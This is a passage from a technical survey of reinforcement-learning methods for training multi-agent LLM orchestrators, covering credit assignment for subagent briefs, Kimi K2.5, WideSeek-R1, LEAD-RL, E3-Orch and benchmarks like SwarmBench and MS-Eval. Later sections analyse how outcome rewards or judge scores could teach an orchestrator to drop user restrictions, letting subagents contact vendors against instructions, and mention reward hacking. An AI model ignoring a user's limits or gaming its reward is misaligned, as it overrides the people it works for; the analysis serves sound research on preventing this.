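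These errors should roughly cancel out, because good briefs lead to right answers more often than bad ones, but that can take many attempts. In the test of SearchSwarm's harness without training, the full set of instructions raised DeepSeek's score from 50.0 to 57.7. Even if better briefs explained the whole difference, a developer would need more than 300 runs with each kind of brief for the gap to reach twice the usual chance variation. A smaller effect, such as that of one added sentence, would need many more.

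Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveys how researchers have dealt with this credit-assignment problem. A method can give credit to a whole team, a role, an agent, a turn or a single message. Of the 84 works the survey collects, 23 assign a signal to individual agents and only two to messages, the level a brief belongs to. Only one of those two estimates how the outcome would have changed if a message had been different. Zhang also found no published method, as of May 2026, for training the decision to stop. The collection is hand-picked and may not be complete, but it suggests that credit for briefs has had little attention.

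### Kimi K2.5: training only the orchestrator

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) is the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Zhang calls the model's training the clearest public example of training an orchestrator from final results. The subagents were fixed copies of the model from an earlier stage of training, and the Kimi team updated only the orchestrator. The training procedure treated a subagent's report like any other tool result.

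The team froze the subagents for two reasons. First, whether the final answer is right or wrong doesn't show which subagents did their jobs, so it is unclear how to reward each one. Second, training both roles together can be unstable. Because frozen subagents don't change between updates, the orchestrator can learn which briefs work for them. To save computation, the team started with small subagents and later moved to larger ones.

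Even when the subagents are frozen, training on the final result gives the same credit to the orchestrator's brief as to its choices about how to split the task, which reports to believe and how to combine them.

The team expected trouble from the outcome reward alone, so it added two temporary terms:

$$r_{\text{PARL}}(x, y) = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x, y).$$

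Here $x$ is the task, $y$ is the solution, and PARL stands for Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning.

| Term | What it rewards | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| $r_{\text{parallel}}$ | starting subagents | "serial collapse", where the orchestrator does everything itself |
| $r_{\text{finish}}$ | subagents completing their subtasks | "spurious parallelism", where it starts many subagents without dividing the work sensibly |
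| $r_{\text{perf}}$ | the success and quality of the final solution | the failure of the task itself |

Serial collapse is a real risk, since the base model in SearchSwarm never called a subagent. But a reward for starting subagents can lead the orchestrator to start useless ones, which the second term is meant to discourage. The team reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so by the end the reward depended only on the final result. Kimi's announcement of the model describes this as encouraging parallelism early and shifting towards task success.

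The finish term comes closest to rewarding good briefs, because a subagent is more likely to complete a clear and achievable subtask. But it also favours easy subtasks and could discourage limits on what the subagent may do. For example, a subagent finding out where vendors store their data will complete its subtask more often if it may write to the vendors and ask. If the brief forbids contact, the subagent may have to return "not found" for some vendors. Leaving out the restriction could therefore earn the orchestrator a higher reward while $\lambda_2$ is above zero.

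The team also chose training tasks that made delegation worthwhile. Many required searching dozens of independent sources or following several lines of reasoning at once, and a single agent would have struggled to finish them within its step limit. The prompts didn't tell the model to delegate.

The resulting system, called Agent Swarm, did much better than the same model working alone:

| Test | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
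|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (filling in tables from the web) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| The team's in-house test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. But the single agent scored 60.6 on BrowseComp when any run that outgrew the context window counted as a failure. When it could discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9, which cuts the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. The in-house test consists of jobs designed to suit parallel work. The report doesn't compare the trained orchestrator with an untrained one or with one trained without the extra reward terms, so these results measure the benefit of subagents more than that of the training.

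The orchestrator briefs each subagent by creating it with a standing prompt and then assigning it a task. According to the tool's description, the prompt should define the subagent's "role, capabilities, and boundaries", but no term in the reward depends on whether the orchestrator specifies those boundaries.

### Critical-path cost

The Kimi team also limited how long a run could take, using a measure it calls critical steps. Of several subagents working at once, only the slowest adds to the total:

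$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \Big),$$

where $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$ and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number taken by its $i$-th subagent. Wu and colleagues use nearly the same quantity under the name critical-path cost. They compare it with the sequential cost, which adds up every agent's steps, and call the ratio of sequential to critical-path cost the speedup.

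In the vendor example with the vague brief, the orchestrator makes one call to start three subagents, and each looks up the same six vendors. The sequential cost is 1 + 18 = 19 steps and the critical path is 1 + 6 = 7, for a speedup of 2.7. With the bounded briefs, the orchestrator first opens the vendor file, and each subagent then looks up four vendors. The sequential cost is 2 + 12 = 14 and the critical path is 2 + 4 = 6, for a speedup of 2.3. The vague brief gets the higher speedup even though it misses half the vendors, because duplicated work counts as work done in parallel. This is why Wu and colleagues interpret speedup alongside accuracy, total tokens and critical-path cost.

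A limit on critical steps encourages the orchestrator to divide work evenly, since one oversized subtask delays everything else. It does much less to discourage overlap, because two subagents doing the same search in parallel take no longer than one.

### WideSeek-R1: training both roles

In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained the orchestrator and subagents together, using one set of weights for both roles. They started from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The tasks were to produce tables, such as a list of every national park in New Zealand with its year of establishment, area, island and regional councils. The orchestrator's only tool let it start up to ten subagents at a time, and the subagents could search and open pages.

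The reward for a run was mostly the item F1 score, which compares each cell of the finished table with the correct one and penalises both missing and wrong entries. Runs also received small bonuses for valid formatting and for opening at least one page, and a small penalty for very long answers. A table in an invalid format scored 0. The training procedure turned this reward into an advantage, as above, and gave the same advantage to every token from every agent in the run. Xu and colleagues chose this simple rule because they expected more complicated ways of sharing credit to create opportunities for reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the task better.

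The rule's weakness, which they acknowledge, is that a wrong table gets the same reward whether the orchestrator wrote bad briefs or a subagent misread a page. They fixed part of this by hand. When a run produced a table in a valid format, they removed from the training data any subagent that had run out of context or turns, so it wouldn't get credit for the result.

The training procedure averages over the agents in a run, so that runs with many subagents don't dominate the update and the orchestrator can't gain simply by starting more. As a result, the orchestrator learns less about delegating from each run as it uses more subagents. After training, the system used about 14 subagents per question, so everything the orchestrator wrote, including all its briefs, carried about a fifteenth of the run's weight in the update.

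On WideSearch, the trained system scored 40.0 on item F1, compared with 31.2 for the untrained model in the same set-up and 28.1 for a single agent trained on the same data. It almost never got a whole table right (0.4% of attempts). When Xu and colleagues replaced only the orchestrator or only the subagents with the trained model, item F1 rose by similar amounts, and replacing both raised it the most. Training therefore improved the orchestrator, but this could be because it split the work better, wrote better briefs, combined reports better or started more subagents. The number of subagents per question did roughly double from 7.2, and the number of searches rose from about 23 to 84.

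The briefs may have stayed simple. In the worked examples in the orchestrator's standing instructions, one brief asks for the ten people from China on the 2025 Forbes list and their rankings, with no guidance on sources, stopping condition or exclusions. This is enough for a lookup in a reference work, and during training the subagents searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia.

Training even a 4-billion-parameter model took about 3,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, and running the agents took nearly 90% of the time in each training step.

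Giving credit to single turns is one way to make better use of each run. *Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains an orchestrator that splits a task and chooses a model and a type of action for each subtask, while the worker models stay fixed. A correct run earns between 0.9 and 1, depending on cost, and an incorrect run earns at most 0.1. The procedure passes part of this reward back to each turn, adds a small bonus or penalty for that turn, and compares the result with those of similar turns in other attempts at the same question. This can separate a good opening plan from a bad decision three turns later. The paper's examples of grounds for the bonus or penalty are whether the plan follows the required format and whether the turn repairs an earlier problem, neither of which concerns what the orchestrator told a worker.

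### LEAD-RL: separate credit for each report

Wu and colleagues' method, LEAD-RL, also trains one model in both roles, but it doesn't automatically give a subagent credit or blame for the team's result. The method assigns credit to each report because a report answers one brief and contains its own evidence and conclusion, so a judge can assess it separately from the final answer.

The team reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it isn't, and the model attempts each question four times. The orchestrator receives the advantage $A$ that results, in full. For each subagent, DeepSeek V4 Pro acts as a judge. It reads the user's question, the correct answer, the brief, the report and the output of the subagent's tools, but not the orchestrator's final answer, and it chooses one of three labels:

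- **Helpful:** the report supplies accurate information, backed by evidence, that helps reach or check the correct answer. Ruling out a plausible wrong candidate counts.
- **Harmful:** the report makes a confident and seriously misleading claim, such as endorsing a wrong candidate or inventing evidence.
- **Neutral:** everything else, including duplicated work, unsupported guesses and honest searches that found nothing.

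If the judge's stated confidence in a helpful or harmful label is below 0.8, the label becomes neutral. A gate then adjusts the advantage according to the label $c$, which is +1 for helpful, 0 for neutral and −1 for harmful:

$$g(+1, A) = \max(A, 0), \qquad g(0, A) = A, \qquad g(-1, A) = \min(A, 0).$$

With the four attempts that had rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, the gate gives these results:

| | In a successful attempt | In a failed attempt |
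|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator, including its briefs | +1 | −1 |
| Subagent with a helpful report | +1 | 0 |
| Subagent with a neutral report | +1 | −1 |
| Subagent with a harmful report | 0 | −1 |

Under shared credit, every subagent in a failed attempt would receive a reward of −1. LEAD-RL gives helpful subagents 0 instead, so the model doesn't learn to avoid good research because of a failure elsewhere.

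The procedure then divides each subagent's gated value by the number of subagents in the run whose gated value isn't zero, and multiplies the result by a weight that falls from 0.4 to 0.2 during training. If a failed attempt early in training has one helpful, one neutral and one harmful report, the three subagents receive 0, −0.2 and −0.2. The orchestrator still receives −1, so LEAD-RL weights the orchestrator's text far more heavily than WideSeek-R1 does.

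### What happens to a good brief in a failed run

LEAD-RL corrects the credit for subagents' reports but not for the orchestrator's briefs. In the example of the cricket match and the wrong sum, the subagent that found the Karachi scorecard did its job, and the judge would probably call its report helpful, so the report would receive 0. The brief that sent it to that match would receive −1, like everything else the orchestrator wrote. In a successful attempt, a vague brief receives +1 even if its subagent returned nothing useful and another subagent's report led to the answer.

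The gate may still help briefs indirectly. If subagents become more reliable, fewer runs will fail because of their mistakes, and the final answer will depend more on what the orchestrator did.

The judge can also penalize a subagent for a fault in its brief. In Stojanovska and colleagues' experiment, the orchestrator mistook a novel for a song. The subagent's report was right about the song but pointed to a wrong answer, so a judge that sees the correct year might well label the report harmful. The subagent would then lose any credit even though it did exactly what the brief asked. The judge does receive the brief, but it is instructed to grade the subagent's contribution.

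Duplicated work is labelled neutral, so training on a successful run reinforces it. Neutral reports are also the most common. On BrowseComp, the judge labelled 31.5% of the final model's reports helpful and 9.9% harmful, leaving almost 59% neutral. If the mix was similar during training, most subagents still received only shared credit.

### What LEAD-RL gained

Wu and colleagues compared three kinds of reinforcement learning on BrowseComp. All three started from the same model, Ling-3-Flash, after supervised fine-tuning.

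| Training | Correct answers (%) | Helpful reports (%) | Harmful reports (%) | Critical-path steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 72.50 | 27.11 | 12.89 | 403.37 |
| Then orchestrator only | 70.39 | 27.42 | 11.21 | 421.76 |
| Then both roles, shared credit | 71.00 | 21.15 | 13.84 | 323.30 |
| Then LEAD-RL | 73.49 | 31.52 | 9.87 | 244.22 |

LEAD-RL scored 2.49 points higher than shared credit, and its critical path was 24.5% shorter. Shared credit also lowered the proportion of helpful reports below its starting level, as one would expect if the model was learning from misassigned credit and blame.

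The accuracy gain from reinforcement learning is less certain than the shorter path. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so chance alone typically moves the difference between two such scores by nearly two points, and the one-point gain over supervised fine-tuning could easily be chance. Ling-3-Flash scored 58.0 with subagents before any of this training, so supervised fine-tuning on selected examples accounts for about 14.5 of the 15.5 points it gained in total. On these questions, reinforcement learning mainly shortened the path.

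LEAD-RL learned to use far fewer steps than the other two methods without any reward for saving them. At the thirtieth update, the smoothed critical path in the training runs was 132 steps for LEAD-RL, 226 for shared credit and 296 for training the orchestrator alone. LEAD-RL and shared credit were each answering about 55% of the training questions correctly by then. Wu and colleagues suggest that more reliable reports reduce the need for follow-up searches, but they didn't measure this directly. After about 50 updates, however, LEAD-RL's path began to lengthen quickly with no lasting gain in accuracy, so the choice of when to stop training matters.

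The orchestrator-only run finished below its starting point, but this is limited evidence against Kimi's approach. Wu and colleagues' version had no rewards for starting subagents or finishing subtasks and no limit on critical steps, and it ran for only 35 updates. They argue against freezing the subagents because a developer who trains only the orchestrator usually deploys the updated model in both roles, so the orchestrator briefs subagents it never trained with. That concern is reasonable, but this experiment doesn't test it separately.

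It is also hard to know how much training contributes to the quality of LEAD-RL's briefs, because its harness already prompts for a bounded objective, the relevant evidence and any unresolved constraints in each one. The harness also has the model check each report against its brief before the orchestrator sees it. This check can't detect a brief that doesn't follow the user's request, because it only compares the report with the brief.

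### Limits that do not change the answer

Suppose one orchestrator passes on the user's rule against contacting the vendors and another leaves it out. If both return the correct table, they get the same reward, so training does not favor the first.

Omitting the restriction may even increase the reward. In an invented example, subagents find every location in 70% of runs when they may only read public documents, and in 80% when they can also email the vendors. An outcome reward would then make the orchestrator more likely to omit the restriction, since briefs without it more often lead to a complete table. The user would get better tables, but the system would be learning to ignore the user's instructions.

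None of these systems' reported results measure this. The Kimi team reports the swarm's accuracy and speed. Xu and colleagues report how much of each table was right and how often the agents used their tools. Wu and colleagues report accuracy, tokens, critical-path cost and the judge's labels. Their harness checks the final answer against the "task constraints", but in a question like the cricket riddle, those constraints are the clues the answer must fit. Cui and colleagues' reward covers correctness, cost and valid formatting.

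The closest thing is in Kimi K2.5's general training, outside the swarm, where the team used judge models to assess "strict instruction following" among other qualities. The model scored 75.6% on AdvancedIF, an instruction-following test. This training may make the orchestrator follow the user's instructions more closely, but it doesn't show that the orchestrator passes restrictions on to its subagents or that they obey them.

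Such a measurement would be difficult on these tasks anyway, because questions about national parks or old cricket matches, like SearchSwarm's puzzles, rarely come with limits on what an agent may do. Kimi's subagents can run code and fill in web pages as well as search, so a missing limit could matter more for them.

A developer could write tasks with explicit limits, give the subagents tools that let them break those limits, and set the reward to 0 whenever a subagent does so. The orchestrator would then have some reason to pass the limits on, but the signal would be weak. Suppose a subagent that wasn't told about a limit breaks it in 15% of runs, the rate assumed in the earlier calculation for the production database. In the other 85%, an incomplete brief would score as highly as a complete one.

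## Scoring the brief itself and using the score as a reward

An outcome reward penalises the orchestrator for omitting a limit only when a subagent happens to break that limit. A score on the brief could penalise the omission every time, because the fault is in the text before the subagent starts. For the score to be useful in training, it has to take few resources to produce, and the briefs that score well have to be the ones that work.

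### Grading a run with a second model

Gao and colleagues built something close to such a score into SwarmBench, which has eight tasks with 50 examples each. The orchestrator can't use tools or answer on its own, so it has to delegate. Three tasks mainly test how it divides the work: solving competition mathematics problems, downloading the right versions of a set of files, and answering questions about more than 24 long documents at a time. Three mainly test how it chooses and instructs subagents: reviewing a scientific paper from several viewpoints, tracing the cause of a software failure, and the treasure hunt on a hidden map. The last two, writing a long survey article and filling in tables from the web, mainly test how it combines results.

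A second model reads the record of each run and gives three scores from 0 to 100, for dividing the task, delegating it and combining the results. It is instructed to judge the orchestrator's actions and ignore whether the final answer was right. To score delegation, it looks for roles that don't overlap, a suitable model for each role, a justified number of subagents, and subtasks that are "concrete, bounded, and actionable". It marks down an orchestrator that starts a subagent and never assigns it a task.

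Only part of this score concerns the text of a brief. An orchestrator that picks excellent subagent models and writes mediocre briefs could get the same score as one that does the reverse. Each run also gets a single delegation score, however many briefs it contains. The instructions don't tell the judge to check whether a brief passes on the user's limits. A judge might count that under "bounded", but a brief can define a subtask clearly and still fail to mention an action the user ruled out.

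To check the judge, Gao and colleagues had one person score 50 runs of each task. On delegation, that person's scores and the judge's had a correlation of 0.770 and a rank correlation of 0.684. This is good enough to compare averages over many runs, but it is weak support for preferring one brief to another that differs by a sentence. With only one annotator, the check also can't show how closely two people would have agreed.

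Ten models served as orchestrators: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Doubao Seed 1.8, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5.1 and two Qwen models. All drew subagents from the same six smaller models. GPT-5.4 did best on six of the eight tasks. The ranking does not include newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.

The judge consistently scored models lower on combining results than on dividing or delegating work, and the weaker models' scores dropped most there. Gao and colleagues conclude that current models are better at handing out subtasks than at combining the reports into one answer. That may well be right, but some of the trouble could start in the briefs. If three briefs ask for the same thing in different formats, the reports will be hard to combine, and the judge may lower the combining score because of it.

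One side experiment tested whether delegation wins only because it uses more computation. A single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent received the same budget as a Haiku 4.5 orchestrator with its subagents, and revised its answer until the money ran out. On survey articles, the single agent scored 31.3, up from 26.2 on its ordinary budget, while the orchestrator scored 40.5. The orchestrator also stayed ahead on the document questions and the web tables, but not on software failures. Its subagents could run on any of the six models, so part of the advantage may come from mixing models.

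### Feeding back experience

Gao and colleagues also tried to improve delegation, but without using the judge's scores. In their method, SwarmExp, a model reads the records of earlier runs and writes three kinds of notes. A "skill" describes a workflow for a type of task. A "trick" is a short rule, for example about waiting for a report or checking its format. A "model card" describes what each subagent model did well and badly. The harness adds the notes to the orchestrator's context on later runs, and the weights stay the same.

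With GPT-5.4 as orchestrator, the score rose from 10.0 to 16.4 on software failures, from 48.2 to 54.7 on survey articles, and from 38.7 to 41.6 on web tables. On the document questions it rose by 0.25, well within the variation of roughly one point between repeated runs. The notes came from runs on SwarmBench, and Gao and colleagues mention no held-out examples, so the gains on new examples may be smaller, although they did instruct the summarising model to leave out task-specific facts.

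Removing the model cards lowered the score by an average of 2.5 points, compared with 1.75 for the tricks and 1.2 for the skills. The orchestrator therefore benefited most from knowing what its subagents could do, which suggests that good delegation depends on which subagent receives the work. Notes from GPT-5.4's runs also helped four other orchestrators in 14 of 16 comparisons. But notes from the wrong kind of task could lower the score, as when Haiku 4.5 scored 19.1 on web tables without notes and 11.4 with notes from the document questions. Gao and colleagues report only task results for SwarmExp, so it isn't clear whether the briefs themselves improved.

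### Matching delegation to a reference plan

MS-Eval scores delegation against a plan written in advance. Ding and colleagues annotated 166 office and research tasks. For 89 of them, the plan specifies when to start subagents, which types to use and what each should do. Ding and colleagues judged that a single agent was efficient enough for the other 77. The under-delegation rate is the share of the 89 tasks on which the orchestrator used no subagents, and the over-delegation rate is the share of the 77 on which it used some.

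A finer score compares how the orchestrator divided the work with how the plan divided it. A model labels each subagent by its kind of work, such as searching for papers or writing a spreadsheet. Subagents that handle the same subtask at the same time count as one unit, and a program matches these units with the units in the plan. Suppose the plan has one unit for reading papers, one for the spreadsheet and one for the slides, and the orchestrator delegates the first two and makes the slides itself. Every unit it delegated was in the plan, so precision is 2/2. It delegated two of the three planned units, so recall is 2/3. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.8.

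The overall index multiplies F1 by the average benefit of delegation. Benefit combines success rate, number of steps and cost, each on a scale where 50% means no difference from a single agent. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this gives 47.4% × 43.8% = 20.8%. The table shows the results for the eight models as percentages.

| Model | Under-delegation | Over-delegation | F1 with plan | Average benefit | Overall index |
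|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9 | 64.9 | 51.1 | 48.0 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.7 | 59.7 | 47.6 | 47.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.8 | 57.1 | 47.4 | 43.8 | 20.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5 | 16.8 | 34.1 | 52.6 | 17.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.9 | 50.6 | 37.0 | 45.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 93.5 | 41.0 | 38.0 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3 | 29.8 | 31.4 | 42.3 | 13.2 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7 | 9.0 | 15.5 | 41.0 | 6.3 |

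These are recent models, though not the latest, since Kanchi's experiments already included Claude Sonnet 5.5.

GPT-5.6 Sol started subagents on almost every task that didn't need them. Kimi K3 delegated on only half the tasks that needed subagents, but it was the only model to improve on success rate, steps and cost together. It still came fourth because its delegation matched the plans poorly. Rewarding a closer match would push Kimi K3 towards the plans and perhaps away from the behaviour that had helped it.

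Ding and colleagues also tested a nearly perfect match by giving DeepSeek-V4-Flash the reference plans and requiring it to follow them. F1 rose to 92.5%, but the success rate stayed level with the single agent's. The number of steps fell slightly, and each solved task cost about 3.2 times as much. The plans may not have been the best ones for this model, or its subagents may have been the weak point.

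Comparisons with a single agent support the same conclusion. Across all eight models, the delegating system did better than the single agent in 625 cases, and in 305 of those the orchestrator did the whole task itself. In 124 other cases, the delegating system failed a task that the single agent solved. More than half of these were subagent failures that carried through to the final result.

The wording of a brief hardly affects any of these scores. Because MS-Eval merges subagents that share a subtask, it would probably count one unit of web research under both the vague and the bounded vendor briefs. The coverage and duplication formulas would give the two briefs different scores, but MS-Eval doesn't use them.

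### Comparing plans from the same starting point

*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained an orchestrator by comparing decisions it made from the same point in a run. In each round, the orchestrator names a milestone, which is a checkable intermediate objective, and writes a plan for reaching it. Each step has a short instruction, a named subagent and a list of the steps it must wait for. Steps that don't depend on each other run in parallel. When the plan finishes, the orchestrator receives a summary and chooses the next milestone or ends the task.

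For each training question, the procedure starts with two complete runs. It picks decisions from them at random, keeps the history before each one, asks the orchestrator to decide again, and runs the rest of the task from there. Some branches replace the milestone and its plan, while others replace only the plan. This gives up to 16 further runs per question. In the vendor example, one branch might send three subagents to research four vendors each, while another sends one subagent to research all twelve. Both branches share the same history, so any difference in their results comes from the plan or from chance.

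Each decision then receives three rewards. The performance reward uses the $n$ runs that continue from the decision, of which $k$ succeed:

$$R_{\text{perf}} = P(\psi_1 > \psi_0), \qquad \psi_1 \sim \text{Beta}(k+1,\, n-k+1), \quad \psi_0 \sim \text{Beta}(1,\, n+1).$$

A Beta distribution models the true success rate given the runs so far. The reward is the probability, under this distribution, that the decision has a higher success rate than one that failed all $n$ times. With eight runs, the reward is 0.50 for no successes, 0.76 for one, 0.96 for three and 0.999 for six.

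The cost reward compares spending on subagents after a decision with spending after the alternatives at the same point. The completeness reward is 1 if the output contains every required field, the steps have no circular dependencies, each step names a subagent that exists, and the plan runs and produces a result. Otherwise it is 0. The procedure puts the rewards on a common scale and adds them with weights of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1.

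"Complete" here means the software can execute the plan. A step that says "find out where they keep customer data" passes, even though the subagent can't know who "they" are. The check is still useful because a plan that doesn't run provides no evidence about success or cost, and without the completeness reward, the share of plans that ran fell from 95.4% to 60.4%. Liu and colleagues don't report how removing the reward affected task scores.

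The harness also reduces the need for complete briefs. The orchestrator is told to write self-contained subtasks and that a subagent will see only the subtask and the outputs of the steps it depends on. But the subagent's prompt also contains the user's whole task and the results of earlier milestones, so a limit that the orchestrator left out would still reach the subagent.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, as the orchestrator and kept the subagents fixed. On seven tests of mathematics, simulated household tasks, online shopping and research questions, it scored 0.7 to 3.8 points higher than the best of the 11 other systems they compared. On GAIA, for example, it scored 20.5 against 17.2. Its performance per token written by its subagents was also 1.16 to 1.59 times that of the best competitor. The next table shows what happened when they changed one part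 of the method.

| Version | Mathematics | Household and shopping | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 52.3 | 66.5 | 14.2 |
| Independent runs instead of branches | 48.8 | 62.3 | 10.0 |
| Plain success rate as the performance reward | 50.1 | 63.2 | 12.5 |
| No cost reward | 50.6 | 65.1 | 13.5 |
| One plan for the whole task, no milestones | 46.3 | 60.7 | 10.3 |

Branching from a shared history helped in all three groups. Planning in stages helped even more in two of them. Without the cost reward, scores fell only a little, but subagents wrote 24% to 82% more tokens.

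The reward still goes to a whole plan, so a vague step and a precise step in the same plan receive the same credit. LEAD-RL separates credit for reports but not for briefs, and Zhang's survey found hardly any work that assigns credit to single messages.

The example runs suggest that E3-Orch mainly learned which subagent should do what. In one run, the task was to find which of the bishops who consecrated the subject of a portrait never became pope. The trained orchestrator and a baseline both found the right answer, but the trained orchestrator used nine steps and gave two to the more expensive subagent, while the baseline used eleven and gave it seven.

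### What it costs to test one brief

To test the effect of a brief directly, a developer could stop a run at the moment of delegation, write two briefs for the same subtask, and run the same subagent several times on each, keeping everything else fixed. If the subtask's result can be checked, the developer can compare the briefs by those results. Otherwise, the orchestrator has to continue to the final answer each time, which takes more compute and adds random variation from its later decisions.

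Suppose the subagent runs eight times on each brief and succeeds six times with the first and three times with the second. The success rates are 0.75 and 0.375, a difference of 0.375. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{8} + \frac{0.375 \times 0.625}{8}} \approx 0.23.$$

The gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, even though one brief did twice as well as the other. If the two briefs were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five. After 16 runs, the developer has only a reasonable guess about which brief is better.

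Detecting smaller differences takes far more runs. The table gives the number required for the expected gap to equal two standard errors, with a hypothetical price of 10 cents per run.

| True success rates | Runs on each brief | Total runs | Cost of one comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.375 | 12 | 24 | $2.40 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 198 | 396 | $39.60 |
| 0.525 and 0.475 | 798 | 1,596 | $159.60 |

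Determining which brief is better in each of 10,000 pairs would cost $24,000 in the first case and nearly $1.6 million in the last. Adding a single sentence to a brief will often make a difference closer in size to that in the last case.

Training doesn't need a reliable result for every pair, though, so the same 16 runs could cover eight different pairs, with one run on each brief. Any one pair's result would be almost useless, but the average over many pairs would show whether a habit, such as giving the reason for a subtask, tends to help. This makes the idea practical for habits that improve most briefs, but less so for a sentence that matters in one brief out of fifty.

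The choice of reward also affects how much information each run provides. Liu and colleagues' performance reward would give the two briefs in this example 0.999 and 0.96, because both did much better than a brief that always fails. This reward suits a small model on hard questions, where the main need is to find anything that works, which may explain why it beat the plain success rate in their tests. The plain success rate more clearly separates two briefs that both work some of the time.

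### How a score can mislead training

A judge takes much less compute than repeated runs, because it reads the brief once. But a model trained on the judge's score also learns from the judge's mistakes. If human and judge scores have a correlation of 0.77, a run that the judge places two standard deviations above average will typically be only about 1.5 above average by the human's scores. The top-scoring runs will therefore include some that the judge overrates. Training makes this worse, because the model starts to write briefs unlike those the judge was checked on.

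The most obvious risk is that the judge will favor longer briefs. A judge that reads only the text can't determine whether a detail will help the subagent, and a more detailed brief looks more careful. Gao and colleagues don't report whether their delegation scores rise with length. Agreement with a human's scores wouldn't rule out this bias, since the human may share it. A developer could test for it by adding empty sentences such as "Be thorough" to a set of briefs and checking whether the scores go up.

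Useless sentences in a brief would mostly waste tokens, but invented details can do real harm, as when GPT-5 described a novel as a song. A judge that rewards specificity might prefer such a brief to one that gives only the title, so the judge needs the user's request and the tool results to check where each detail came from.

An orchestrator may also learn to write for one particular subagent. If it trains with a weak model, it may learn to spell out every step, and a stronger model would then follow a worse method than it would have chosen. If it trains with a strong model, it may learn to leave gaps that a weaker one can't fill. The evidence from E3-Orch is fairly reassuring. Its orchestrator trained with small Qwen subagents, and when Liu and colleagues replaced them with GPT-5-mini, it still led on every test, though its average lead fell from 2.4 points to 2.1. It also coped with a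 third subagent model that it hadn't trained with.

That evidence mostly covers switching to stronger subagents, and every subagent could read the user's task. Switching to weaker subagents that see only the brief would be a harder test. Scoring each brief with several subagent models and averaging the scores is one safeguard, but it multiplies the number of runs.

The more serious problem is that a score can check the form of a brief and miss the user's limits. Take the bounded vendor brief and delete its instruction not to contact a vendor:

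| Score | Effect of the deletion |
|---|---|
| Completeness in E3-Orch | none, because the plan still runs |
| F1 in MS-Eval | none, because the subagent still does web research |
| Delegation score in SwarmBench | probably little, because no line of the rubric asks about the user's limits |
| Coverage and duplication | none, because the list of vendors is the same |

A model could train on all four and become very good at dividing work while it continued to drop the user's restrictions.

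### What a reward for the user's limits would need

The training tasks would need explicit limits and tools that can violate those limits, as they would under an outcome reward. Whoever writes a task would also list its limits so that a judge could check each brief against the list.

The judge should look for a direct prohibition, because merely mentioning a missing approval rarely stopped Sun and colleagues' agents. A brief that says "the user has some concerns about contacting vendors" should not count as containing one.

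The penalty also has to be large enough. In the earlier invented example, leaving out the ban on contacting vendors raised the average outcome reward by 0.10. Let $\alpha$ be the penalty for an omitted limit, $d$ the share of omissions the judge catches and $f$ the share of correct briefs it wrongly penalises. Including the ban pays off only if

$$\alpha\,(d - f) > 0.10.$$

The penalty must be above 0.125 if the judge catches 90% of omissions and wrongly penalises 10% of correct briefs, and above 0.33 if it catches 60% and wrongly penalises 30%. With the larger penalty, the weaker judge's mistakes would add a lot of noise to the reward for good briefs.

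Penalising only omissions would teach the orchestrator to forbid everything. The tasks should therefore come in pairs that differ only in what the user allows. For example, one user forbids contact with the vendors, and another asks the system to write to them. An orchestrator that always bans contact would fail the second task, and the outcome reward would correct it. The reward shouldn't penalise every limit the user didn't state, because the orchestrator has to set some of its own. The vendor brief, for example, also forbids opening an account, which the user never mentioned.

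The easiest way to earn the reward would be to copy every limit the user has set into every brief. For explicit limits, this is reasonable and uses few tokens, and a harness that could find the limits in the conversation could do it without training. Training would matter more for remarks that imply a limit, such as "we're in the middle of negotiating with Cedar". Such remarks are also the hardest to score, since Pochampally's human labellers often disagreed about whether an agent should go ahead. A first version of the reward would do better to cover only limits the user stated outright.

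No published system appears to have trained an orchestrator on such a reward. Liu and colleagues reward success, low cost and plans that run, while SwarmBench and MS-Eval do not measure whether the orchestrator passes on limits. MasDrift's office tasks, which reserve certain actions for the user's approval, already provide some of the material. MasDrift used them only for testing, so a developer who trained on some of them would have to hold out the rest to measure the result.
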